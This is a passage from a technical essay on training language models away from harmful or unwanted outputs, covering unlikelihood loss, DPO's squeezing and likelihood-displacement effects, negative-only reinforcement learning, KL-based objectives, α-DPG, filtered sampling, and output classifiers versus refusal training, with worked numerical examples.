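to the ordinary loss. Here c runs over the words that appeared earlier in the passage, except the correct next word, and α sets the strength. The sequence-level version works on the model's own text. The model continues a 50-word opening for 100 words, software marks every word that belongs to a repeated sequence, and the loss penalizes the marked words. Welleck and colleagues used this version for only 1,500 updates, about half of which applied the earlier loss instead.

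| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Distinct words across continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 10,800 | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 13,200 | 26.9 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 15,400 | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per word on real text, so lower is better. Perplexity got slightly worse, while repetition fell by more than four fifths and vocabulary grew. Crowdworkers preferred the last model's text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. Nucleus sampling from the ordinary model already avoids much of the repetition, and crowdworkers preferred the last model's text to that in 59% of comparisons, a difference that isn't statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the last model's text in 83%.

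Margaret Li and colleagues extended the method to dialogue in 2020 and also used it to discourage replies that contradict what a chatbot said earlier. Welleck and colleagues mention a related method by He and Glass (2019) for preventing generic and malicious replies.

### What one step does to the other replies

Suppose that each possible output has its own logit and that c is the bad one. Raising c's logit changes its probability at the rate p_c(1 − p_c), and raising another output's logit changes it at the rate −p_c p_i. Differentiating −log(1 − p_c) divides both rates by 1 − p_c. A gradient step of size η therefore

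- lowers the logit of c by η p_c, and
- raises the logit of every other output i by η p_c p_i / (1 − p_c).

Here the logit of each other output rises in proportion to that output's probability, so likely outputs gain probability relative to unlikely ones. The odds among these outputs would stay the same only if all their logits rose by the same amount.

In this example, E is the bad reply and η is 20, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible in one step. E's logit falls by 1, and the logits of A to D rise by 0.42, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.11.

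| Reply | Start | Exact filter | One unlikelihood step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.460 |
| B, acceptable | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.310 |
| C, acceptable | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.132 |
| D, acceptable | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| E, harmful | 0.050 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Odds of A over D | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The step removes nearly three quarters of E's probability, but it also makes C and D rarer, although nothing was wrong with them. Further steps continue this drift. When there is only one bad reply, 1 − p_c equals the average yes-or-no reward, so small unlikelihood steps follow the same path as the reward-only training that Sinha and colleagues analysed. That training steadily widens A's lead over D.

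The loss does not reverse this, because it is zero for every distribution that gives E no probability. Welleck and colleagues always combined it with ordinary training on real text, which specifies how to distribute the remaining probability. Other methods explicitly train the model to match the filtered distribution.

### Lowering the log-probability directly

DPO penalizes a rejected reply by lowering log p, whereas unlikelihood training lowers −log(1 − p). A step of size η on log p_c lowers the logit of c by η(1 − p_c) and raises every other logit i by η p_i. An unlikelihood step moves the logits in the same direction but is p_c/(1 − p_c) times as large. That factor is 1/19 when p_c is 5% and about one millionth when p_c is one in a million.

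The difference matters most after a bad reply has become rare. Suppose E has a probability of one in a million, and A to D have their filtered probabilities of 0.421, 0.316, 0.158 and 0.105. One direct step with η = 5 changes these four to 0.627, 0.278, 0.063 and 0.032. The step makes E even rarer, which has little effect, but it also cuts D's probability by more than two thirds. An unlikelihood step with the same η would leave all four unchanged to five decimal places.

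DPO does multiply each step by a weight that shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. But that weight depends on the relative likelihood of the two replies, not on how rare the rejected reply is. With β = 0.2, the weight is still about a quarter of its initial value after the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one have grown 22,000-fold.

DPO also raises the winner's log-probability in the same step. If every reply had its own independent logit, the winner's would rise by η, the loser's would fall by η, and the two effects on all other logits would cancel exactly. But replies are sequences of tokens. After the first token where the winner and loser differ, the model computes a separate next-token distribution for each, so nothing directly offsets the downward push on the loser's remaining tokens.

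### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) investigates why the probability of the preferred reply often falls along with that of the rejected one when developers use DPO for a long time on replies written by people or other models. In the experiments, none of the tracked replies became more likely during DPO, including variants of the preferred and rejected replies, so the probability must have moved to outputs that weren't tracked.

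They explain it by what they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down one output of a softmax, two things are guaranteed. That output becomes less likely, and the output that was most likely among the rest becomes more likely. They also describe three tendencies:

- Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- If the distribution is already concentrated on a few outputs, every output except the top one may lose.
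- The rarer the penalized output was, the stronger the effect.

The direct step on E at one in a million shows this on a small scale, as only A gained probability. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for simple classifiers with one output, but caution that it is more complicated in a language model, where upward and downward pushes interact over many tokens. Their account could also explain why heavily trained models sometimes repeat the same phrases, since the most likely token at each step gains the freed probability.

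Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the size of the shift in *Gradient-Gated DPO* by training Pythia-410M, a small open model, with DPO on a public set of human preferences. The log-probability of the preferred replies fell by 11.9 nats and that of the rejected replies by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9. Replies unrelated to the comparison fell by 27.6 nats, slightly more than the rejected ones. The training still succeeded by DPO's own measure, because the gap between preferred and rejected replies grew by 14.5 nats.

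*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same pattern in models that process images and text. It traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected replies to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's loss on such pairs is small, but its built-in weight often doesn't shrink enough to keep the update small. The paper therefore attributes the problem to the oversized penalty on rejected replies, not to preference optimization itself.

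### Likelihood displacement

When training makes an output less likely, the probability it loses can go to outputs that are worse than the ones training was meant to remove. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the preference loss improves but the preferred reply becomes less likely. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good replies and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

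Their simplest experiment used a single prompt, to which the model had to reply with one token indicating whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also became less likely, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

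The cause lies in how the model computes logits. A token's logit is the inner product of the model's internal state and a vector for that token. Razin and colleagues show that training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, and the logit rises for any token whose vector points in the remaining direction.

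A made-up example with two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis, shows how this can go wrong. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the winner minus the loser is (−0.5, −1). Its inner product with "Never" is −1.75, with "No" −0.5 and with "Yes" +0.5. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the training requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

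The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt in a benchmark of unsafe requests, they drew two replies from the model being trained and labelled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both replies were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO, aiming only to make them refuse. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

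For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, as with "Never" and "No". Razin and colleagues found the same drop when they trained only on pairs in which neither reply was a refusal.

To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. The score sums the states along each reply, then takes the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. On two general preference datasets, preferred replies lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores, while two simpler similarity measures didn't predict the loss. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also prevented it, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding ordinary training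 on the preferred replies prevented the drop too, but it raised refusal rates less than removing the similar pairs did.

### Training only on wrong answers

These results suggest that penalizing bad outputs can reduce variety, but an experiment on mathematics found nearly the opposite. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates reinforcement learning with an automatic answer check into two parts, one that raises the probability of right answers and one that lowers the probability of wrong ones.

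They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions per problem. One version trained on only the correct solutions and another on only the incorrect ones. Neither used a KL penalty. For comparison, they ran GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses both kinds of solution. They then drew 256 solutions to each test problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

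| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

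Training only on wrong answers raised first-try accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, although the model was never given a correct solution to imitate. With 256 attempts per problem, it still solved as many problems as the untrained model. Training only on right answers gave a similar first-try gain, but on MATH the model solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had four or more attempts per problem.

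At k = 256, wrong-answer training only ties with the untrained model on MATH and AMC23, so Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they report that it improves results at every k up to 256. It does better on AIME 2025, but only by two problems, solving 16 of the 30 instead of 14. The harm from training only on right answers is clearer.

Results with a second model were similar. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode switched off. Training it to make wrong answers less likely raised its first-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement.

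Their explanation is based on the gradient. Reinforcing a right answer raises the logits of its tokens and lowers all others, including those of tokens in other right answers. Penalizing a wrong answer lowers the logit of a sampled token in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and raises the logit of every other token i in proportion to p p_i, where p_i is the probability of token i. This is the unlikelihood step multiplied by 1 − p. The step is small when p is close to 1, so the penalty has little effect on ordinary grammar in a wrong solution. Training on a problem also stops once the model no longer gets it wrong.

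Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves the model's prior preferences among the alternatives. In the five-reply example, this holds only roughly, since the same step raised the odds of A over D from 4.0 to 5.5. Their measurements support the conclusion better than the formula does. On test problems, the model's entropy stayed close to its starting level throughout training on wrong answers but dropped quickly when they trained only on right answers.

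Pass@k can miss a large loss of variety, though. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 draws, so a method could make most correct solutions much rarer without lowering pass@256 by much. Training only on wrong answers also made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of updates, but adding right answers at a tenth of the weight avoided this decline.

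### Common and rare bad outputs

The findings may differ because Zhu and colleagues penalized outputs that the model often produced, whereas the squeezing effect is strongest for outputs that it almost never produces. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, not a controlled comparison, but the arithmetic supports it.

Suppose one direct step with η = 0.67 lowers A, treated as a common wrong answer, and a separate step from the same starting probabilities lowers E. Both steps raise the ratio of B's probability to D's by 14%, so probability is spread less evenly over the remaining replies. Lowering A frees enough probability that D still rises from 10% to 11%, but lowering E frees so little that D falls to 9%.

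Mathematics resembles the first case, because wrong answers were common before training. The untrained model got 37% of its first answers wrong on MATH and 94% on AIME 2025. The repetitions that Welleck and colleagues penalized were also common, since they were the model's most likely words, and the number of distinct words rose after training. Drawing new samples in every round is a further safeguard, because once a wrong answer becomes rare, the model seldom writes it and training seldom penalizes it. Ren and Sutherland make a related argument for why DPO tends to work better on replies sampled from the model during training than on replies from elsewhere.

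The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues fits less well, because both replies in each pair came from the model itself. Two features may explain the difference. They drew the pairs once and trained on them repeatedly, so training could keep penalizing a rejected refusal after it had become rare. The two replies in each pair were also very similar, which they identify as the main cause. Common outputs are therefore safer to penalize than rare ones, but only if training keeps drawing new samples and doesn't penalize too much of what good replies share with bad ones.

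Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning with new samples. In their tests, GRPO tended to lower pass@128 for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and raise it for a 7-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the smaller model starts with a more concentrated distribution, which makes squeezing worse. But we can't conclude that penalties caused the smaller model's drop, because GRPO also reinforces right answers, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment reinforcing right answers did most of the damage on its own.

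This explanation suggests that training against harmful replies will work less well than the mathematics results imply. A model that already refuses most harmful requests usually produces few harmful replies, so a developer needs many samples to find one. Using harmful text from people or other models is easier, but the model being trained is likely to assign such text a low probability, and the squeezing effect is strongest on low-probability text. An unlikelihood loss would do less unintended damage than a direct penalty on log p because its effect weakens as the harmful reply becomes less likely. For the same reason, it would do little to remove the probability that remains on that reply.

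The choice of bad examples involves another trade-off, because borderline examples may be both the most useful for teaching a model to distinguish acceptable replies from harmful ones and the most likely to lower the probability of acceptable replies. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that nearly correct answers teach a model much more than random wrong ones, and it trains a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions. Razin and colleagues found the most displacement in pairs of similar replies.

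### Three remedies

Removing the penalties would avoid the problem, but they seem to help. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO and found that the penalty on rejected replies had no clear effect on the model's behaviour on data like the training data. Late in training, however, it did affect behaviour on unfamiliar data, which suggests that it may help DPO generalize. Recent proposals therefore try to make the penalties more selective.

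Mouiche and Bahi weaken the penalty on replies that are already rare. They compute s, the geometric mean of the probabilities of a rejected reply's tokens, and multiply the reply's term in the DPO loss by

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(s − 0.10))).

If the average token has a probability of 0.2, g is 0.99 and the loss is nearly unchanged. At 0.1, g is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. Using the geometric mean keeps long replies from counting as rare just because they are long. A second version uses the reply's least likely tokens instead of the average.

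With this gate, the log-probability of Pythia-410M's preferred replies rose by 1.2 nats instead of falling by 11.9, and that of unrelated replies fell by 1.4 nats instead of 27.6. Rejected replies still lost about 7.3 nats, which makes them roughly 1,500 times less likely. This seems a good tradeoff for removing harmful text, since the gate mainly reduces suppression of replies that are already very unlikely. The improvement is much smaller over the best earlier method, Cal-DPO, which ties the rewards implied by the model to fixed targets. Without any gate, Cal-DPO raised preferred replies by 1.0 nats and lowered unrelated ones by 3.0. Mouiche and Bahi also report benefits on models of up to 7 billion parameters. An average over unrelated replies doesn't show whether the odds among them stayed the same.

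A second group of remedies protects what good and bad answers have in common. A wrong solution to an algebra problem may contain nine correct steps and one error, and penalizing the whole solution also makes the correct steps less likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the earlier analysis to GRPO, where the probability of correct answers may barely rise or even fall. His remedy reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong answers where that penalty would make correct answers less likely.

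*ResRL* (2026) uses the model's internal states to decide how strongly to penalize each token of a wrong answer. It finds the main directions along which the states of correct answers vary, and projects each token's state onto them. The penalty grows with the residual, the part of the state that the projection doesn't capture, so a token that resembles part of a correct answer receives a weaker penalty. On mathematics, *ResRL* reports a score 9.4% higher than training only on wrong answers when averaged over 16 samples, and 7.0% higher on pass@128. This supports the idea that plain penalties also damage good material. The same approach could matter for safety, because harmful and harmless answers about chemistry have much in common, but the reported tests cover only mathematics, code, agent tasks and function calling.

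Huo and colleagues leave the penalties as they are and try to undo their effect afterwards. Their method, SPS, alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model trains on a selection of its own earlier samples, favoring those to which it assigns low probability. This moves some probability back from the dominant answers to the rare ones.

The SPS paper states that SPS consistently beats the other reinforcement learning methods on pass@128, but its results are mixed. Across two model sizes, three amounts of training data and five sets of competition problems, SPS scored higher than GRPO in 16 of 30 comparisons, tied in 8 and scored lower in 6. The gains are mostly in the smaller model, and a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem. The corrective phases last only four steps at a thousandth of the normal learning rate, so it isn't obvious that they cause all of the improvement.

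SPS would be a poor choice for removing harmful text because its corrective phase raises the probability of unlikely samples. In the mathematics experiments, these could include wrong answers, but that does little harm when a program checks the final answer and a user needs only one correct answer in 128 samples. If the unlikely sample is reply E, the corrective phase would restore some of the probability that the penalty had just removed.

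## Training a model to match the filtered distribution

The filtered distribution specifies where the probability of bad replies should go, which a penalty on those replies does not, so a developer could make this distribution the training target. If the training succeeded, the model would write only acceptable replies, in their original proportions, and no one would have to draw and discard bad ones. In practice, training brings a model closer to the target without reaching it, and the remaining error depends on how the training objective measures distance from the target.

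### Why an exact match is out of reach

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so fine-tuning never removes a reply completely, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. A model trained on text without the word "bad" will write that word less often but can still write it.

They also prove that for some checks, no practical model can get the probabilities exactly right. Suppose a model writes a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, and the filter keeps only texts with a correct solution. Checking a solution is quick. But a model that matched the filtered distribution token by token could never write a puzzle that has no solution, so it would need a quick way to tell which puzzles have one. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are quick to check but not to solve. This is a worst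 case, and it doesn't show that a realistic filter for harm is as difficult to match. But Dymetman notes that researchers suspect the same problem with checks as simple as whether a text contains a certain word.

### Forward and reverse KL as objectives

When a model q can't match the filtered distribution p*, the training objective determines which errors it makes. The forward KL divergence, KL(p*, q), weights each reply by its probability under p*, while the reverse KL divergence, KL(q, p*), weights it by its probability under q.

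Two imperfect models of the five replies show the difference. The starting model has the right odds among A to D but gives E 5% of the time. A second model has the right odds among A, B and C but never gives D.

| | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, which sometimes gives E | 0.051 | infinite |
| Model that never gives D | infinite | 0.111 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes a missing acceptable reply and is lenient about bad ones. Reverse KL does the opposite.

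Every softmax model gives bad replies some probability, so its reverse KL to the filtered distribution is infinite, and this divergence can't be used to compare such models. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids the problem by minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted distribution, which leaves bad replies a little probability. With a yes-or-no reward, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one as β shrinks, but Dymetman argues that a very small β can make the model collapse onto a few acceptable replies.

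### How a small KL penalty can lead to collapse

Without a KL penalty, a yes-or-no reward gives the filtered distribution no advantage over repeating one acceptable reply. The penalty breaks the tie, because training then maximizes

(share of acceptable replies) − β × KL(q, a).

For a small enough β, the filtered distribution scores higher than any given alternative. But if the model can't represent it, training is limited to the distributions the model can represent. Among these, as β shrinks, even a small advantage in the share of acceptable replies outweighs a large loss of variety.

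Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs with starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are acceptable. The table compares the filtered distribution with two others, one broad and one narrow. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn a distribution into the filtered one. The scores in the last two rows are calculated with the formula above.

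| | Filtered | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the acceptable outputs | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 |
| Share of acceptable outputs | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Total variation distance from filtered | 0 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence from the start (nats) | 0.693 | 0.441 | 1.223 |
| Score at β = 0.2 | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.735 |
| Score at β = 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.968 |

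The filtered distribution scores highest in both cases. If it is unavailable, the broad distribution scores higher than the narrow one at β = 0.2. The narrow one scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064, even though it puts 88% of its probability on a single output.

Dymetman expects language models to be in this position because narrow distributions are easy to represent. A model only has to learn one token at each position to repeat one correct answer, whereas matching the filtered distribution requires getting the probabilities right at every point where acceptable replies diverge.

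He tests the idea on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is acceptable if its first and last tokens are equal. The trained model chooses the third token by looking only at the second, so it can't represent the filtered distribution. The starting model produces an acceptable sequence about 35% of the time. The filtered distribution is about as varied as seven equally likely sequences, but training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β = 0.2, and on 000 alone when β = 0.1. The same pattern appears with eight different random starting models.

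Dymetman also finds the model of this restricted kind with the lowest forward KL. This model stays much closer to the filtered distribution, but only 39% of its sequences are acceptable, barely more than at the start. Forward KL avoids the collapse here by leaving most of the bad outputs in place, so it would not help a developer trying to remove harmful replies.

He calls the collapse a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. Real language models are far more flexible than his three-token model. The model's inability to represent the target also isn't the only cause of collapse. When he let the third token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered distribution exactly, but it still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that the path training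 takes can concentrate probability even among equally rewarded replies.

### Choosing and implementing the penalty

Developers can avoid some of this pressure by using a larger β. Dymetman suggests first choosing the share of replies that should be acceptable, μ, and then calculating

β = 1 / (ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − A₁)/A₁]),

where A₁ is the starting acceptance rate. For a target of 90%, this gives β = 0.23 if 10% of replies are acceptable at the start and 0.45 if half are. The same β therefore aims at very different shares on different prompts.

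A strong penalty can also prevent learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model with β = 0.3 on several tasks. On one called PantryPlan, the model's diversity score stayed near its starting value (0.93, from 0.91), and pass@8 was 83%. On another, MathIR, pass@8 was only 21%, compared with 82% for a method that kept retraining the model on correct solutions it had found earlier. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, finding that the penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy, and that it works best when the starting model is already capable.

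Popular software may not apply the intended KL penalty. Computing the KL divergence over all possible replies is infeasible, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimates, each of which can be subtracted from the reward or added to the training loss. Only one of the four combinations gives the correct gradient on average, and GRPO popularized a different one. With a third, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so it doesn't keep the model near its starting point. So when a model loses variety despite a KL penalty, the implementation may be part of the cause.

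### Fine-tuning on accepted replies

The simplest way to train with forward KL is to draw replies from the starting model, discard those that fail the check and continue ordinary next-token training on the rest. The accepted replies are exact samples from the filtered distribution. Ordinary training minimizes the average of −ln q(y) over them, and

KL(p*, q) = Σ p*(y) ln p*(y) − Σ p*(y) ln q(y).

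The first sum doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the training loss lowers the forward KL, apart from sampling error. When the filter is a yes-or-no check, a developer can get samples from the target by rejection sampling, as long as the acceptance rate isn't tiny. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) rules out forward KL as impractical because it requires such samples, which is too pessimistic for this case.

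If the acceptance rate is tiny, most of the computing goes into replies that the developer throws away. The model can also overfit to a fixed set of accepted replies and make those replies too likely.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises a different objection: fine-tuning can make a model forget more than reinforcement learning does. When the training data come from elsewhere, the model has to assign probability to them, and may therefore assign less to what it could do before. Reinforcement learning trains on replies the model already writes, so it can preserve other abilities. The objection is weaker when the data are the model's own accepted replies, because the target then includes the acceptable replies it already gave to those prompts.

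### Correcting the odds during training

KL-DPG, the method that Khalifa and colleagues used, also minimizes forward KL, but it draws new replies from the model as it trains. (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient.) Each update changes the log-probability of a sampled reply in proportion to

p*(y)/q(y) − 1.

A bad reply always gets a weight of −1. An acceptable reply gets a positive weight if the model produces it less often than the filtered distribution does, and a negative weight if more often. Suppose that partway through training A's probability has risen to 0.60 and D's has fallen to 0.05, while their targets are 0.421 and 0.105. KL-DPG then gives A a weight of −0.30 and D a weight of 1.11. These weights push the odds of A to D back towards 4 to 1, whereas a yes-or-no reward would treat the two replies alike.

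Kruszewski and colleagues generalize this to α-DPG by raising the ratio to the power 1 − α before subtracting 1. Their full method also caps the weights at 10 and subtracts the average weight of other replies to the same prompt. Before those adjustments, the weights in this example are:

| Reply | α = 0 (KL-DPG) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, too common | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.0004 |
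| D, too rare | 1.11 | 0.45 | 0.0007 |
| E, harmful | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, A and D have almost the same weight, so training does little more than separate acceptable replies from bad ones, as reinforcement learning without a KL penalty does. Intermediate values of α give a family of divergences between forward KL, at α = 0, and reverse KL, as α approaches 1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that these divergences split into one part that depends on the probability of bad replies and another that depends on the odds among acceptable ones. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit, so reducing bad replies takes priority over preserving the odds among acceptable ones.

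To calculate p*(y), the method also needs the starting model's acceptance rate on each prompt. In the experiment, estimating this rate from the four replies already drawn for training worked about as well as using 128 extra samples.

### A test on mathematical proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for the Lean checker. They took about 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used four attempts at each of 128 problems, and the reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. They then drew 256 proofs for each test problem.

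The last column below converts their entropy figures for tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof, into an effective number of equally common tactics.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Effective number of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 16.7 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 5.2 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 14.4 |
| GRPO, with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 8.4 |
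| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 14.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 14.2 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 10.4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 4.8 |

The model trained using GRPO without a penalty did much better than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model was already ahead at 16 attempts and solved 11 more problems at 256. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times in a row.

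With α = 0.25, the model solved more problems than any other model in the study and beat the starting model at every number of attempts, but its first-attempt score was 8 points below GRPO's. Raising α increased accuracy and reduced coverage. At 0.999, the results were close to GRPO's, as expected from the theory.

α-DPG has only a small advantage over other ways of preserving variety. Its score of 88.5% corresponds to 177 of 200 problems solved, compared with 173 for the starting model and 174 for GRPO with a strong KL penalty. At α = 0.9, it roughly ties with the bonus for unlikely proofs. The experiment gives good evidence that unpenalized GRPO makes the model's outputs less varied, but only weak evidence that α-DPG is better than a well-chosen penalty or bonus.

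None of these models matches the filtered distribution, which would produce a correct proof every time on any problem the starting model can solve. With α = 0.25, 38% of attempts still fail. The measurements also don't show whether the relative probabilities of correct proofs stayed the same. Pass@256 requires only one success, and the tactic counts include failed attempts, so removing bad proofs could explain part of the drop in those counts.

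The study covers one task and one starting model, and its checker, Lean, is almost perfect, far more reliable than any filter for harmful text. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that failing the check more often does little harm in theorem proving but could matter more if developers used the method to enforce policies on a model's behaviour. For such uses, they point to methods that keep a filter in place after training.

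### Training first and filtering afterwards

Kim and colleagues combine training and filtering in a method called GUARD. They train a model to approximate the filtered distribution, then draw replies from it until one passes the check, so every returned reply is guaranteed to pass. The training reduces the number of draws needed.

Write q′ for the trained model's distribution after filtering. They prove that

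KL(p*, q) = KL(p*, q′) − ln(acceptance rate of q).

The first term on the right measures how far the odds among acceptable replies have shifted, and the second measures how much sampling is needed. Neither can be negative, so lowering the forward KL on the left lowers the upper limit on both. For example, the single unlikelihood step described earlier left the distribution over the five replies 0.020 nats from the target, with 0.014 from E's remaining probability and 0.006 from the shifted odds. A filter eliminates the first part, but A would still be 5.5 times as likely as D instead of 4 times.

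In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing", which it did about once in 435 tries. Kim and colleagues compared three ways to raise the acceptance rate: asking for the word in the prompt, fine-tuning on accepted samples, and KL-DPG. KL-DPG worked best when its early samples came from a prompted model, because it then had more accepted samples to learn from. This raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, or one accepted text in about 2.4 tries. In a second test, GPT-2 had to write very happy endings for stories with sad openings, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

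Prompting also raised the acceptance rate but changed which acceptable texts the model wrote. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the beginning, while exact filtering of the original model spread the word fairly evenly through the text. A score for how often samples shared five-word sequences was 0.032 with exact filtering, 0.040 with KL-DPG and a filter, and 0.156 with prompting and a filter. Every text in all three sets passed the check, so the pass rate doesn't measure how well a method preserves the original model's relative odds among acceptable texts.

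Training is worthwhile only when acceptable replies are rare and the same check is used often. Kim and colleagues used about 800,000 samples to train a model to include the word "amazing". The trained model needs about 433 fewer draws per accepted text, so it makes up for those samples after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for the training updates. If 95% of replies are acceptable before training, as in the five-reply example, plain rejection sampling is exact and rarely needs a second draw, so training gains almost nothing.

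The guarantee also covers only what the filter checks. If the filter wrongly accepts a harmful reply, that reply is part of the target distribution, and training towards the target makes it more likely.

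## Output classifiers compared with refusals trained into the model

Developers mostly use two designs to stop a chatbot from giving harmful replies. An output classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the generator's internal activations, that decides whether users may see a reply. It leaves the generator's weights alone, so every reply it lets through is one the generator would have written anyway. Refusal training teaches the generator itself to decline harmful requests by adjusting its weights with examples or rewards that favour refusing them. The generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so this training can also change its replies to harmless prompts.

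An output classifier checks the reply, while refusal training mostly teaches a model to react to the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) worded a request for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two ways. o3, an OpenAI model that had refusal training, answered one version in full and refused the other.

Some systems add an input classifier, which checks the prompt. When it flags a prompt, it blocks every reply the model could have written, including acceptable ones.

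### What the system does with a flagged reply

When a classifier flags a reply, the system can draw another one, show a fixed message, or pass the request to a second model. The table shows the results of each option in the five-reply example, with a classifier that always catches E and never flags A to D. The last column is for a cautious second model that gives reply A 80% of the time and otherwise refuses.

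| | Start | Draw again | Fixed message | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| B, acceptable | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| C, acceptable | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| D, acceptable | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| E, harmful | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message or refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
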